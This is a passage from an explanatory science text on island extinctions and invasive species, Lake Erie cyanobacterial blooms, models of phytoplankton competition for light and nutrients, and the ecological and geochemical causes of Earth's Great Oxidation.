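Kristen Saban and John Wiens studied 912 extinctions from the past 500 years and found that invasive species, such as rats, pigs and goats, were the main cause on islands, while habitat loss was the main cause on continents (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). Losses were most frequent among molluscs and vertebrates and relatively rare among plants. Extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago. The record has large gaps, because conservationists have formally assessed only about 7.5% of known plants and animals (Butler Nature, 2025, *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth*).

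Almost two-thirds of those 912 species lived on islands. Jeschke's study found no sign that mammals and birds invade small islands more successfully than large ones or continents, so easier entry may not explain the high share. Island species have less room to escape, and many had evolved without large predators. A rat or cat that reaches every part of a small island leaves them no refuge, whereas a plant that loses ground to a competitor can often survive in a steep, dry or shaded spot.

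Few extinctions have been attributed to competition from invaders, but this might be because not enough time has passed. A tree that lives for 300 years can survive for centuries after an invader arrives, even if none of its seedlings do. Davis raised this possibility, as did Sax and Gaines. Researchers can't test it by counting the species that remain, but they can track seedlings. If a native species still increases from low numbers among the invaders, it is not headed for extinction, but if its seedlings fail everywhere, it is.

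Counts for a whole island or country also miss local losses. Argentine ants, for example, can remove most of the native ants from an area without causing any global extinctions. *Meta-analysis reveals negative but highly variable impacts of invasive alien species* (Skinner, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) found that invaders harm insects overall, but that the effect varies greatly between groups such as beetles and flies.

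Local species numbers can also rise while the worldwide number falls. Suppose two islands each have 100 plant species found nowhere else, and each loses five and gains the same 80 from the mainland. Both now have 175 species, but the world has ten fewer, and the islands, which had no species in common, now share 30% of their combined flora. Real islands are becoming more alike in this way, according to research by Thomas Matthews and colleagues described in *Islands account for nearly 75% of global extinctions* (Justamante, 2026). Hawaii has lost 70% of its land bird species and the island of Rodrigues all its native reptiles, while widespread species have arrived on islands across the world. *Biological invasions* (2025) reports that the rate of new introductions has risen for centuries, and researchers expect it to keep rising.

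## Cyanobacterial blooms in lakes

Cyanobacteria can take over a lake in weeks, whereas cheatgrass and Argentine ants took decades to spread across a region. Cyanobacteria, often called blue-green algae, are bacteria that use water in photosynthesis and release oxygen. In a bloom, they multiply until they turn the water green, and they may form a floating scum. Often a single genus then makes up most of the phytoplankton.

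Western Lake Erie, on the border between the United States and Canada, has a bloom of the genus *Microcystis* every summer. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) tracks it by satellite, and NOAA's *2025 Lake Erie Harmful Algal Bloom Seasonal Assessment* rates the 2025 bloom as mild. It began in early July in Maumee Bay, at the lake's western end, and peaked in late August at 411 square miles (about 1,060 square kilometres). It shrank quickly in early September, but a weak bloom lasted until late October. The 2019 bloom covered about 700 square miles, according to AP.

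The 2026 bloom covered more water at its peak than the 2025 bloom. NOAA's *Lake Erie Harmful Algal Bloom Forecast* (2026) put it at 100 square miles on 28 July, and NOAA reported 260 a week later. By 24 August it had reached as much as 480, according to The Blade's *Algal bloom now up to 480 square miles in size* (2026). These areas are approximate, because clouds hide the lake and strong wind mixes the cells too deep for satellites to detect.

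Many strains of *Microcystis* produce microcystins, toxins that damage the liver. In late July and early August 2026, toxin levels in western Lake Erie were below the limit for recreation. They had exceeded that limit by 2 September, when NOAA estimated the bloom at 380 square miles. In 2014, a toxic bloom shut down the drinking water supply in Toledo, Ohio, for two days.

### From a shortage of nutrients to a shortage of light

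Blooms need large amounts of nutrients, especially phosphorus, which reaches Lake Erie mainly from farm fertiliser and sewage. The Maumee River supplies 5% of the water flowing into the lake but 50% of the phosphorus that feeds the blooms, according to Outdoor News' *Western Lake Erie’s algal bloom likely to be mild to moderate* (2025).

NOAA therefore bases its summer forecast on how much usable phosphorus the river carries between March and July. For 2026, its *Western Lake Erie HAB Seasonal Forecast* (2026) predicted a severity of 3.5 on an index of the bloom's mass during its peak 30 days. A value above 7 means a particularly severe bloom. The index was 4.2 in 2024 and 2.4 in 2025.

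Extra phosphorus also changes what phytoplankton compete for. When phosphorus is scarce, cells are sparse and light reaches deep into the water. As phosphorus increases, cells multiply and shade those below them, until light becomes the limiting resource. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) modelled this change and found that the ratio between nutrients determines which species win in nutrient-poor water, while the total supply matters more in nutrient-rich water. There, the best competitor for light can shade out all the others. At intermediate supplies, two or three species can often coexist.

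### How competition for light works

Stirring can spread a nutrient evenly through a lake, but light always enters from above and fades with depth. Huisman and Weissing (1994), in *Light-Limited Growth and Competition for Light in Well-Mixed Aquatic Environments*, built a model of competition along this gradient. For one species in well-mixed water, the light that reaches the bottom is:

I_out = I_in × exp(−(k·N + K)·z)

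I_in is the light at the surface, z is the depth, and N is the number of cells per unit volume. Each cell absorbs light in proportion to k, and K covers absorption by everything else in the water. With several species, their k·N terms are summed.

As a species multiplies, the light at the bottom (I_out) falls until growth only just replaces losses. This level is the species' critical light intensity. A rival with a lower critical intensity can still grow, darkening the water until the first species declines. The species with the lowest critical intensity should therefore exclude all the others, whatever their starting numbers.

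Huisman, Jonker and colleagues (1999), in *Competition for Light Between Phytoplankton Species*, measured these quantities in glass vessels 5 centimetres thick. The vessels were lit from one side, so "bottom" here means the far side. The incoming light was 60 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, and K was 0.072 per centimetre. Without algae, 60 × exp(−0.072 × 5), or about 42 in the same units, would reach the far side.

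The green alga *Scenedesmus* had a k of 0.700 and, in the fitted model, settled at 0.57 million colonies per millilitre. Its exponent is (0.700 × 0.57 + 0.072) × 5 = 2.36, which leaves 5.7 units of light. Another green alga, *Chlorella*, has much smaller cells, with a k of 0.0291, but reached 21.6 million per millilitre. Its exponent is 3.50, which leaves 1.8 units.

The same measurements show how fast one alga should replace the other. Growth was almost proportional to the average light in the vessel, which is (I_in − I_out) / ln(I_in / I_out), while a pump removed 1.5% of the culture every hour. An established *Scenedesmus* population leaves an average light of 23.1 units. A few *Chlorella* cells would grow by 2.1% an hour in that light, a net gain of 0.6%, and double in about five days, so *Chlorella* passes the invasion criterion. An established *Chlorella* population leaves an average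 light of 16.6 units, in which *Scenedesmus* grows by only 1.1% an hour. *Scenedesmus* therefore fails the criterion, and a small group of its cells would halve about every seven days.

### Testing the theory in the laboratory

Huisman and colleagues also grew two cyanobacteria, *Aphanizomenon* and a strain of *Microcystis*. They grew each of the four species alone and used the results to predict what would happen in mixtures. They supplied enough nutrients that halving or doubling the dose did not change the final populations. They estimated each species' critical intensity by measuring the light that passed through a culture once its population had stabilized, and also by fitting the model to the culture's whole growth curve.

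| Species | Critical intensity, measured | Critical intensity, fitted | Species it displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chlorella* | 2.75 | 1.80 | All three others |
| *Microcystis* | 2.85 | 2.30 | *Aphanizomenon*, *Scenedesmus* |
| *Aphanizomenon* | 2.44 | 2.64 | *Scenedesmus* |
| *Scenedesmus* | 6.49 | 5.71 | None |

The fitted values correctly predicted the outcome for every pair, and head starts did not change it. *Aphanizomenon* multiplied faster than *Microcystis* and formed a dense population, but *Microcystis* still displaced it. Small numbers of *Chlorella* invaded an established *Scenedesmus* culture, but *Scenedesmus* could not invade established *Chlorella*. *Chlorella* also accidentally contaminated one of the cyanobacteria experiments on day 67 and spread.

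The test was less decisive for the three species with similar critical intensities, because the measured values would have ranked *Aphanizomenon* first. Huisman and colleagues think these values were misleading because *Aphanizomenon* absorbs more green light than the others, so less total light passes through its culture. They also acknowledge that the better match with the fitted values could be a coincidence.

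*Chlorella*, a common green alga, can outcompete two common cyanobacteria in well-mixed water. This is evidence against the idea that cyanobacteria dominate nutrient-rich lakes simply because they tolerate shade better than green algae, although four species are too few to compare the two groups in general.

Passarge and colleagues (2006), in *Competition for nutrients and light*, ran similar tests with five freshwater species at phosphorus levels from very low to very high. Every competition ended in exclusion. The species that competed best for phosphorus also competed best for light, so more phosphorus alone would not have changed the winner. The species' traits suggest that if the best competitor for phosphorus had been a poor one for light, the outcome would have depended on which species was established first.

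These experiments make the diversity of lake plankton harder to explain, but they used steady white light and constant mixing. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* (Burson, Stomp and colleagues, 2019) showed that species equally good at competing for nutrients can coexist if they use different colours of light.

### Floating above the competition

*Microcystis* cells contain gas-filled structures that make them float. In calm water, they rise to the surface, where they get the most light and shade everything below. They lose this advantage in a constantly stirred vessel. Warm weather helps them by weakening mixing, because warm water is lighter than the cold water beneath it and stays on top.

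Lake Nieuwe Meer in Amsterdam, which is 18 metres deep on average, provided a whole-lake test. *Microcystis* dominated the lake almost every summer in the 1980s and early 1990s. The water authority could not cut the nutrients much, because the lake connects to the city's canals and to water from nearby farmland. In 1993 it began pumping air through seven perforated tubes near the lake bed to stir the water. In later summers, diatoms and green algae dominated instead.

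For *Changes in Turbulent Mixing Shift Competition for Light Between Phytoplankton Species* (2004), Huisman, Sharples and colleagues switched off the air for 19 days in the summer of 2002 to test whether competition for light could explain the change. They calculated the strength of mixing from tiny temperature differences and put it into a model of floating and sinking species. On average, mixing was 30 times as strong with the air on.

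In the model, *Microcystis* floats up at 50 centimetres an hour, so a cell would take 36 hours to rise 18 metres in still water. Turbulence would take about 220 days to carry it that far with the air off, and about seven days with the air on. The mixing time is 147 times the floating time with the air off and 4.9 times with it on. *Microcystis* wins in the model when this ratio is above about seven.

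In the simulations, *Microcystis* and its competitors, diatoms and green algae, all start scarce. With weak mixing, both groups increase at first. *Microcystis* then forms a layer that absorbs nearly all the light in the top metre, and the diatoms and green algae decline, although they can grow six times as fast in good light. With strong mixing, *Microcystis* declines instead, because it spends much of its time in the dark, where it is the less efficient competitor. The two groups coexist only in a narrow range between these conditions. *Microcystis* therefore doesn't need a head start to take over calm water. It is the better competitor there, and its abundance then adds to its advantage.

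There was no similar untreated lake for comparison, so something else that changed in 1993 could explain the result. With the air on, mixing was only slightly above the level needed in the model, and it varied widely between places and depths. However, the nutrient supply remained high, and researchers have seen similar changes in other lakes and rivers after mixing increased.

Other traits help only some cyanobacteria. *Aphanizomenon* can turn nitrogen gas into a form it can use, which gives it an advantage when phosphorus is plentiful but dissolved nitrogen runs short. *Microcystis* cannot do this, so this ability does not explain its blooms in Lake Erie. *Microcystis* usually lives in colonies that are too large for many small grazing animals to eat, and its toxins can harm some of those that try. As a result, grazers eat more of its competitors than of *Microcystis*.

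### Lakes that stay dominated after nutrients fall

In shallow lakes, thread-like cyanobacteria can remain dominant even after people reduce the supply of phosphorus. Scheffer, Rinaldi and Mur (1994), in *On the Dominance of Filamentous Blue-Green Algae in Shallow Lakes*, explained this by assuming that these cyanobacteria compete better than other algae in dim water and make the water dimmer per unit of phosphorus than other algae do. A fuller version appeared in 1997.

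An invented lake shows how these assumptions could keep it dominated. It is 2 metres deep, and the water itself absorbs 0.3 per metre. Each milligram of phosphorus per litre supports enough green algae to add 6 per metre, or enough cyanobacteria to add 12. Cyanobacteria have the advantage when less than 10% of the surface light reaches the bottom. The light formula then gives:

| Phosphorus, mg per litre | Light at the bottom under green algae | Light at the bottom under cyanobacteria | Outcome |
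|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30% | 17% | Green algae win |
| 0.10 | 17% | 5% | Whichever is established stays |
| 0.20 | 5% | 0.5% | Cyanobacteria win |

As phosphorus rises, green algae dominate this lake until the concentration reaches about 0.14 milligrams per litre. Cyanobacteria then take over, and when phosphorus falls again, they stay dominant until it reaches about 0.07. Between these levels, whichever group is already dominant stays dominant, which is called a priority effect. Scheffer and colleagues suggested that in this range a brief shock, such as flushing the lake with clean water, might be enough to remove the cyanobacteria.

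The Dutch lakes Veluwemeer and Wolderwijd fit this pattern. *Cyanobacterial dominance in the lakes Veluwemeer and Wolderwijd, The Netherlands*, which covers 1969 to 1996, reports that cyanobacterial dominance in summer approached 100% above 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per litre. At 0.05 or below, thread-like cyanobacteria almost disappeared. Between these levels, their dominance could be high or low.

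Phosphorus stored in the mud could also explain slow recovery, because it can keep returning to the water for years after the inflow becomes cleaner. This would keep the concentration in the water high, whereas with a priority effect cyanobacteria persist even after the concentration has fallen. The Dutch figures are for phosphorus in the water, so release from the mud alone cannot easily explain why cyanobacterial dominance was sometimes high and sometimes low at the same concentration. Differences in weather or grazing between years could still explain it.

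The theory also depends on which species share the lake. *Chlorella* displaced both cyanobacteria in the laboratory, so shade tolerance does not always protect cyanobacteria from green algae.

Lake Washington, beside Seattle, recovered soon after the surrounding towns diverted their treated sewage away from it between 1963 and 1968. Phosphorus fell quickly, and by the mid-1970s the cyanobacteria that had dominated in summer were scarce. The lake averages more than 30 metres deep, and phosphorus that settles to the bottom of a deep lake is less likely to return to the sunlit water in summer.

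Western Lake Erie is shallow, but one year's bloom does not seem to determine the next. The bloom severity index fell by more than 40% between 2024 and 2025, to a level within the range that NOAA had forecast largely from that spring's phosphorus. Reducing the phosphorus supply should therefore shrink the blooms fairly soon. *In the fight against Lake Erie algal blooms* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that an Ohio programme has already received credit for reducing the fertiliser that reaches the lake.

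### How blooms end

Cold and wind end most Lake Erie blooms. NOAA attributes the late-October end of the 2025 bloom to cooler water and stronger mixing. The 2026 bloom had weakened by early October, which forecasters attributed partly to falling temperatures (Windsor News Today, *Weakened algae bloom now present in western Lake Erie*, 2026).

A bloom can also shrink before the weather changes. In 2025 the rapid decline came in early September, several weeks earlier than in other recent years, and NOAA's assessment gives no cause. Blooms sometimes use up the available phosphorus or nitrogen, and viruses that infect cyanobacteria can burst their cells. Crowding helps these infections spread, as it does among Argentine ants. Bursting cells release their toxins into the water, which can stay dangerous after the visible scum is gone.

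A bloom seldom lasts long enough to eliminate its competitors. If another alga halved every seven days, as *Scenedesmus* is predicted to when competing with *Chlorella*, a two-month bloom would reduce it to about 1/400 of its starting number. If it started at one million cells per litre, more than 2,000 per litre would remain. The survivors can multiply again when the season changes, much as Hutchinson suggested to explain plankton diversity. Some *Microcystis* cells survive the winter on the lake bed and can start another bloom the following summer.

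### Strains within a bloom

A bloom of one species can contain many genetically different strains, some toxic and some harmless. The effective number of types is therefore higher when counted by strain than by species. Satellite images do not reveal this variety, and neither does identifying cells by shape alone.

Conditions inside the bloom affect which of these competing strains does best. Van de Waal, Verspagen and colleagues (2011), in *Reversal in competitive dominance of a toxic versus nontoxic cyanobacterium*, grew a toxic and a nontoxic strain of *Microcystis* together. The toxic strain could keep growing with less carbon dioxide and won when carbon dioxide was scarce. The nontoxic strain could grow in dimmer light and won when carbon dioxide was plentiful and light was scarce.

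A dense bloom takes up carbon dioxide faster than the air replaces it, so its growth could shift the advantage towards strains like the toxic one. *Microcystis* would still dominate the lake, but the bloom would become more dangerous. A shift like this might have contributed to the rise in Lake Erie's toxin levels between early August and September 2026. However, the bloom also grew over those weeks, and more cells of the same strains could also have raised them. Measuring the share of cells that carry the genes for making microcystins would help distinguish these explanations.

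## The oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere

Early cyanobacteria released oxygen that changed the atmosphere more than two billion years ago, and the change has lasted, unlike a *Microcystis* bloom, which is over by winter. The air contained almost no oxygen before then, and it is now 21% oxygen. The bacteria used a new process, oxygenic photosynthesis, which uses light to take electrons from water and gives off oxygen as waste. Cyanobacteria, algae and plants all use the same reaction today.

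### Electrons from water

Photosynthetic cells need electrons to turn carbon dioxide into sugars. The older kinds of photosynthesis, called anoxygenic because they release no oxygen, take electrons from hydrogen gas, hydrogen sulphide or dissolved iron. These give up electrons fairly easily, so one photosystem, a cluster of pigments and proteins that captures light, is enough. Water holds its electrons much more tightly, so splitting it takes two photosystems working together, as *Cyanobacteria in Sulfidic Spring Microbial Mats Can Perform Oxygenic and Anoxygenic Photosynthesis* explains.

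On the early Earth, hydrogen and iron came largely from volcanoes and from hot springs on the sea floor. Anoxygenic bacteria could grow only as fast as these supplies arrived. Cyanobacteria used water instead, which was always available in the sea, so only light and nutrients, especially phosphorus, limited their growth.

Using water as an electron donor is a large advantage only where other donors are scarce. Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues (2021), in *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, point out that anoxygenic bacteria still dominate sunlit water that has no oxygen. Their simpler form of photosynthesis may need less energy, and hydrogen sulphide can block the oxygen-producing machinery. Some cyanobacteria shut that machinery down when sulphide is present and use the sulphide instead of water.

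### A disputed gap

Geologists call the first lasting rise of oxygen in the air the Great Oxidation and date it to between about 2.43 and 2.22 billion years ago. The clearest evidence comes from sulphur isotopes. In air without oxygen, ultraviolet light drives reactions that leave an unusual mix of these isotopes in sediments, and this mix disappears from younger rocks. Grains of pyrite and uraninite, which break down in contact with oxygen, also disappear from river sediments, while beds stained red by rust become common. Olejarz and colleagues estimate that oxygen rose from less than 0.001% of today's level to between 1% and 10%.

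Researchers agree less on how fast this happened. Geochemists first thought the sulphur signature vanished once, over 1 to 10 million years, but *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event* notes possible evidence of both earlier and later disappearances. In 2021, Simon Poulton and colleagues reported that the oxygen came in pulses, according to Discover's *Earth's First Stable Dose of Oxygen Nearly Ended All Life*.

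The origin of oxygenic photosynthesis is harder to date. Isotopes in South African rocks suggest some free oxygen about 3.2 billion years ago, which would put the origin roughly 900 million years before the Great Oxidation. *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis*, which estimates ages from genetic differences, places the first oxygen-producing cyanobacteria between 3.0 and 2.5 billion years ago. The later date would be only about 100 million years before the Great Oxidation. Some researchers have modelled the Great Oxidation as a direct response to oxygenic photosynthesis, with almost no delay.

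Chemical traces of short-lived oxygen, or "whiffs", once seemed to show that the gap was long. According to ELSI, a research institute in Tokyo, two studies in 2007 reported a whiff in the 2.5-billion-year-old Mount McRae Shale of Western Australia. A later analysis attributed the molybdenum in the shale to volcanoes and the signs of oxidation to fluids that seeped in hundreds of millions of years after it formed. Cosmos reports that the team concluded that the air held negligible oxygen for the 150 million years before the Great Oxidation.

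That removes one piece of evidence for early cyanobacteria but doesn't show that they were absent. They could have been releasing oxygen that never built up in the air.

### What kept oxygen low

Oxygen reacts readily with volcanic gases and dissolved iron, so on the early Earth these reactions could have removed it as fast as bacteria made it. Oxygen would then accumulate only when production rose or these chemical sinks weakened. Researchers have proposed that the sinks could have weakened because hydrogen escaped to space and left the planet more oxidised, because volcanoes began to emit gases that react less readily with oxygen, or because cooler sea-floor springs released less iron.

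Goldblatt, Lenton and Watson (2006), in *Bistability of atmospheric oxygen and the Great Oxidation*, argued that the atmosphere has two stable oxygen levels, one below 0.001% of today's and the other above 0.5%. Ozone, which forms from oxygen, causes the difference. At the low level there is no ozone layer, so ultraviolet light reaches the lower atmosphere and splits water vapour. The fragments speed up the reaction between oxygen and methane, which removes oxygen. Above roughly 0.001–0.002% of today's level, an ozone layer starts to block the ultraviolet light. Methane then uses up oxygen more slowly, so oxygen rises and the ozone layer thickens.

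In Goldblatt and colleagues' model, a 3% increase in photosynthesis could start this process, and oxygen would take about 50,000 years to reach the high level. Going back would take 3 to 7 million years and a much larger disturbance, which may be why oxygen never returned to its old level. But the threshold does not explain the whole delay. If oxygen had been near the threshold, ordinary fluctuations would soon have pushed it over, so they think the sinks were too strong to allow a high level for most of the time before the switch. The supply of iron or similar substances would still have had to fall first.

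Goldblatt and colleagues assumed that oxygenic photosynthesis was already well established and used today's marine productivity in their main calculations. If cyanobacteria were instead scarce, the delay in oxygenation needs an ecological explanation.

Ozaki, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Anoxygenic photosynthesis and the delayed oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere*, proposed that older photosynthesisers intercepted the phosphorus. Much of the phosphorus in surface water comes up from deeper water, together with dissolved iron. Bacteria that can live on iron in very dim light would reach both first. The researchers grew a modern strain of such bacteria, KB01 from Kabuno Bay in East Africa, and found that it kept growing after dissolved phosphate had fallen below 4 billionths of a mole per litre.

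They then modelled a column of seawater with both kinds of photosynthesiser. The iron users took the phosphorus in the lower layer until they ran out of iron, and cyanobacteria got only what was left. The outcome depended on the ratio of iron to phosphorus in deep water. In a global version of the model, a ratio near 400 strongly suppressed the cyanobacteria, and a ratio of 100 gave about 1% of today's oxygen level. Below about 20, oxygen rose without an additional trigger. Oxygen removed the iron that the older, iron-using bacteria needed. It also stopped rust from carrying phosphorus to the sea floor, which left more for the cyanobacteria.

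Ozaki and colleagues estimate that the ratio was between 700 and 2,000 before the Great Oxidation and about a tenth of that in the following eon. These estimates are rough, and the global model holds the ratio fixed, although rising oxygen would change it.

More fundamentally, the early iron users may not have been so good at living in dim light. *Granick revisited* argues that bacteriochlorophyll, the pigment that anoxygenic bacteria use, evolved late. On this view, cyanobacteria first drove these bacteria out of the bright surface water, and the shade then favoured pigments that absorb other colours. Ozaki and colleagues had already argued that the relevant genes are very old and well conserved. They also varied the growth and light requirements in the water-column model tenfold in each direction, with little effect on the result.

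Later work has strengthened the case for phosphorus. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* reports that phosphate in ancient carbonate rocks rose and fell with carbon isotopes that reflect the burial of organic matter. More phosphorus may have raised oxygen production, but in Ozaki and colleagues' model, more oxygen also raises phosphorus. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* describes a model by Horne and colleagues in which an earlier origin of oxygenic photosynthesis leads to a longer delay, because small oxygenated patches of ocean bury phosphorus efficiently.

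### A model of the competition

Olejarz and colleagues reduced the contest to five quantities: anoxygenic bacteria (A), cyanobacteria (C), dissolved iron (F), phosphate (P) and oxygen (O). Relabelled, and without small terms for migration, their equations are:

dA/dt = A·F·P − A

dC/dt = g·C·P − C

dF/dt = sF − F − A·F·P − F·O

dP/dt = sP − P − A·F·P − C·P

dO/dt = m·C·P − v·O − F·O

The units are chosen so that most of the rates equal 1. Iron and phosphate enter at the rates sF and sP. Anoxygenic bacteria need both to grow. Cyanobacteria need only phosphate, reproduce at a rate set by g, and make oxygen in proportion to m. Reactions with other substances, such as volcanic gases, remove oxygen at the rate v. Oxygen also removes iron from the water by rusting it (F·O).

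The invasion criterion gives the tipping point. Suppose that anoxygenic bacteria are established and their numbers are steady. Their births then equal their deaths, so F·P = 1. They use iron and phosphate in equal amounts, which means that F − P = sF − sP. A few cyanobacteria can increase if g·P is above 1, or P is above 1/g. At exactly that point, F equals g, so the cyanobacteria fail as long as:

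sF − sP > g − 1/g

With g = 10, the right-hand side is 9.9, so cyanobacteria can invade once the iron supply exceeds the phosphate supply by less than 9.9. Either a drop in iron or a rise in phosphate can allow this. Extra phosphate helps because the anoxygenic bacteria multiply until they run short of iron, leaving some phosphate unused.

Once cyanobacteria are established, they hold phosphate at 1/g. Anoxygenic bacteria can return only if iron stays above g, and oxygen keeps removing it. The cyanobacteria keep them out if:

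m·(g·sP − 1) > (v + g)·(sF − g)

Whether the two conditions overlap depends on how fast other reactions remove oxygen. Olejarz and colleagues ran examples with g = 10, m = 10 and a phosphate supply of 80. The conditions then give these outcomes:

| Iron supply, sF | Fast oxygen removal (v = 100) | Slower oxygen removal (v = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Anoxygenic bacteria win | Anoxygenic bacteria win |
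| 95 | Anoxygenic bacteria win | Whichever is established stays |
| 86 | Both coexist | Cyanobacteria win |
| 70 | Cyanobacteria win | Cyanobacteria win |

When removal is fast, the cyanobacteria start to spread once the iron supply falls below 89.9, and they displace their rivals completely at 82.6. Oxygen rises gradually in between, and would fall again if the iron supply recovered. When removal is slower, the cyanobacteria take over suddenly at 89.9 and stay dominant unless the iron supply rises above 98.8. This is a priority effect, and it occurs because the cyanobacteria's waste destroys what their rivals live on. In general, the switch is sudden if v is below g·(m − 1), which is 90 in these examples.

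The model weakens explanations based on chemical sinks alone. When cyanobacteria are rare, they produce so little oxygen that even a large fall in v barely changes the amount in the air. A change in the sinks could still start the takeover, but only if enough cyanobacteria kept arriving from refuges such as lakes and rivers, where iron may have been scarcer.

The advantage of anoxygenic bacteria in iron-rich water is an assumption based on where they live today. Nobody knows the ancient values of m and v well enough to determine which of the model's regimes Earth was in. Repeated pulses of oxygen would fit the gradual, reversible version better, unless the disturbances were large enough to cross both thresholds.

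### Was there an oxygen catastrophe?

Many accounts describe the Great Oxidation as a mass extinction. Poulton told *Discover* that it was arguably "the biggest poisoning event of Earth's history", and *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the extinction one of the most disastrous biological events the planet has known. The same paper states that oxygen reached a pressure of about 150 millimetres of mercury, which is close to today's level and at least nine times the usual geochemical estimate.

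The argument for a catastrophe rests mainly on chemistry. Oxygen damages cells that lack defences against it, and most bacteria of the time were anaerobes, which live without oxygen. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* considers a mass extinction highly likely for this reason but acknowledges that direct evidence "remains scant". Bacteria seldom fossilise, and the few fossils rarely show how a cell got its energy. Genomes come only from the descendants of survivors, so even if half of all anaerobic lineages had died out, neither fossils nor genomes would necessarily show it.

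There are reasons to doubt a sudden die-off. Even if the switch took only 50,000 years, as in Goldblatt and colleagues' model, bacteria dividing once a month would have had 600,000 generations in which to adapt or move. Oxygen stayed far below today's level, and the deep ocean seems to have remained mostly rich in dissolved iron, and therefore without oxygen, for more than a billion years. Huge numbers of cells could have died at the surface while their relatives survived below.

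Cold may also have killed organisms. Oxygen destroys methane, a greenhouse gas, and Goldblatt and colleagues estimated that the loss of methane would have cooled the planet by 4 to 9 °C. Ice reached almost to the equator in some of the glaciations of this period, so even if an extinction were proven, oxygen poisoning might not have been the cause. Life as a whole survived, however. Luo, Junium and colleagues (2018), in *Nitrogen fixation sustained productivity*, concluded that microbes able to use nitrogen gas kept the ocean productive after the oxidation.

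Popular accounts sometimes merge this story with a separate event about two billion years ago. In 2019, Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues proposed that photosynthesis fell sharply then, based on barite from the Belcher Islands in Hudson Bay, a mineral that preserves a record of atmospheric oxygen. ZME Science (2019) reported the barite as evidence of a mass extinction. But the proposed fall came some 400 million years after oxygen began to accumulate, and ScienceAlert describes it as life having outgrown the available oxygen, so it is not evidence that oxygen killed the anaerobes. The proposal also concerns how much organic matter life produced, which can fall without any species dying out. According to ScienceAlert, ancient sediments in Russia may contradict the proposal altogether.

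### How bacteria adapted, and where anaerobes live

Living bacteria provide better evidence of which lineages adapted to oxygen than of which died out. In *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation*, Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2025) inferred that most bacterial phyla, the broadest groups, had anaerobic ancestors and began using oxygen after the Great Oxidation. In an earlier version of the study, *An evolutionary timescale for Bacteria calibrated using the Great Oxidation Event* (Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues, 2023), the researchers trained a program to predict from a bacterium's genes whether it can grow in oxygen. The program was more than 95% accurate for living species. They then reconstructed the genes of ancestors on a family tree of 1,007 genomes and used the program to predict which of those ancestors could grow in oxygen.

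In the 2023 version, 38 of 49 phyla had anaerobic ancestors, and 68 of 84 shifts to aerobic life came after the Great Oxidation. The dating method partly built in this timing, because it treated aerobic ancestors older than the event as unlikely unless other evidence outweighed that assumption. But the assumption also improved the fit to separate evidence from gene transfers, which can happen only between lineages alive at the same time. The finding that most phyla began as anaerobes doesn't depend on the dates.

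At least three lineages of bacteria used oxygen before the Great Oxidation, the oldest by nearly 900 million years, according to a study described in the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's *Molecular clock analysis shows bacteria used oxygen long before widespread photosynthesis*. The oldest was an ancestor of the cyanobacteria, so bacteria may have been able to use traces of oxygen before they could make it.

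Liao, Chen and colleagues (2026) date the first aerobic bacteria later, to about 2.7 billion years ago, in *Noncanonical genetic markers resolve the pre-GOE emergence of aerobic bacteria*. They classified 80,787 genomes using 40 widely shared genes and found that about 48% belonged to anaerobes. This is a share of sequenced genomes, not of all bacteria, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that oxygen reduced anaerobes to a remnant. They also found that anaerobes stayed diverse throughout Earth's oxygenation.

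Anaerobes now live wherever oxygen does not reach or other organisms use it up, such as in deep mud, stagnant water and animal guts. Anoxygenic photosynthesisers also need light, so many live just below cyanobacteria, in deeper water or in the lower layers of microbial mats. In a sulphur-rich habitat that resembles the early Earth, *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* found that microbial communities were extremely diverse where oxygen was absent and markedly less diverse in the water that oxygen reached.

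Some anaerobes evolved after the Great Oxidation. *Phylogenomic Evidence for the Origin of Obligate Anaerobic Anammox Bacteria* dates one group of strict anaerobes to about 2.1 billion years ago, when oxygen was already in the air. These bacteria live by combining ammonium with nitrite, which forms mainly where other microbes use oxygen. Animals later provided more anaerobic habitats in their guts, and many lineages that returned to life without oxygen now live only inside hosts. Davín and colleagues found signs that anaerobes have diversified faster than aerobes during the last 200 million years, though few branches of the evolutionary tree are young enough to test this.

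### Takeover by a trait

Cyanobacteria are a lineage (a common ancestor and all its descendants) that includes many competing species. No single species took over the planet during the Great Oxidation the way *Gilbertiodendron dewevrei* takes over a stretch of forest.

Oxygenic photosynthesis spread more widely than the lineage that evolved it. It seems to have evolved only once, among the cyanobacteria. Later, a more complex cell took in a cyanobacterium and kept it alive, and the cyanobacterium's descendants became chloroplasts, the parts of algal and plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. *Spermatophyta Molecular Clock* gives this as the accepted origin of chloroplasts. A chloroplast is a cyanobacterium by descent, but the rest of a plant is not, because the plant's ancestors acquired photosynthesis by taking in a cyanobacterium rather than being replaced by cyanobacteria.

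The ability to breathe oxygen moved even further beyond the lineage where it evolved. Bacteria passed the genes for it to distant relatives, and Davín and colleagues attribute the spread of aerobic life over hundreds of millions of years largely to such transfers. A lineage of anaerobes could therefore survive the rise in oxygen by acquiring a trait that had evolved elsewhere. *Julbernardia* trees under *Gilbertiodendron* and native ants facing an Argentine ant supercolony cannot acquire traits from other lineages in this way.

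How complete the takeover looks therefore depends on what one counts. Nearly all photosynthesis on land and in oxygenated, sunlit water now gets its electrons by splitting water, so if one counts ways of obtaining electrons, the effective number of types is close to one. Counting by species or lineage gives a much higher number, because the organisms that split water are so varied. *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects* treats the episode as one pattern of interaction between life and its surroundings displacing another, a change that affected which organisms were common.

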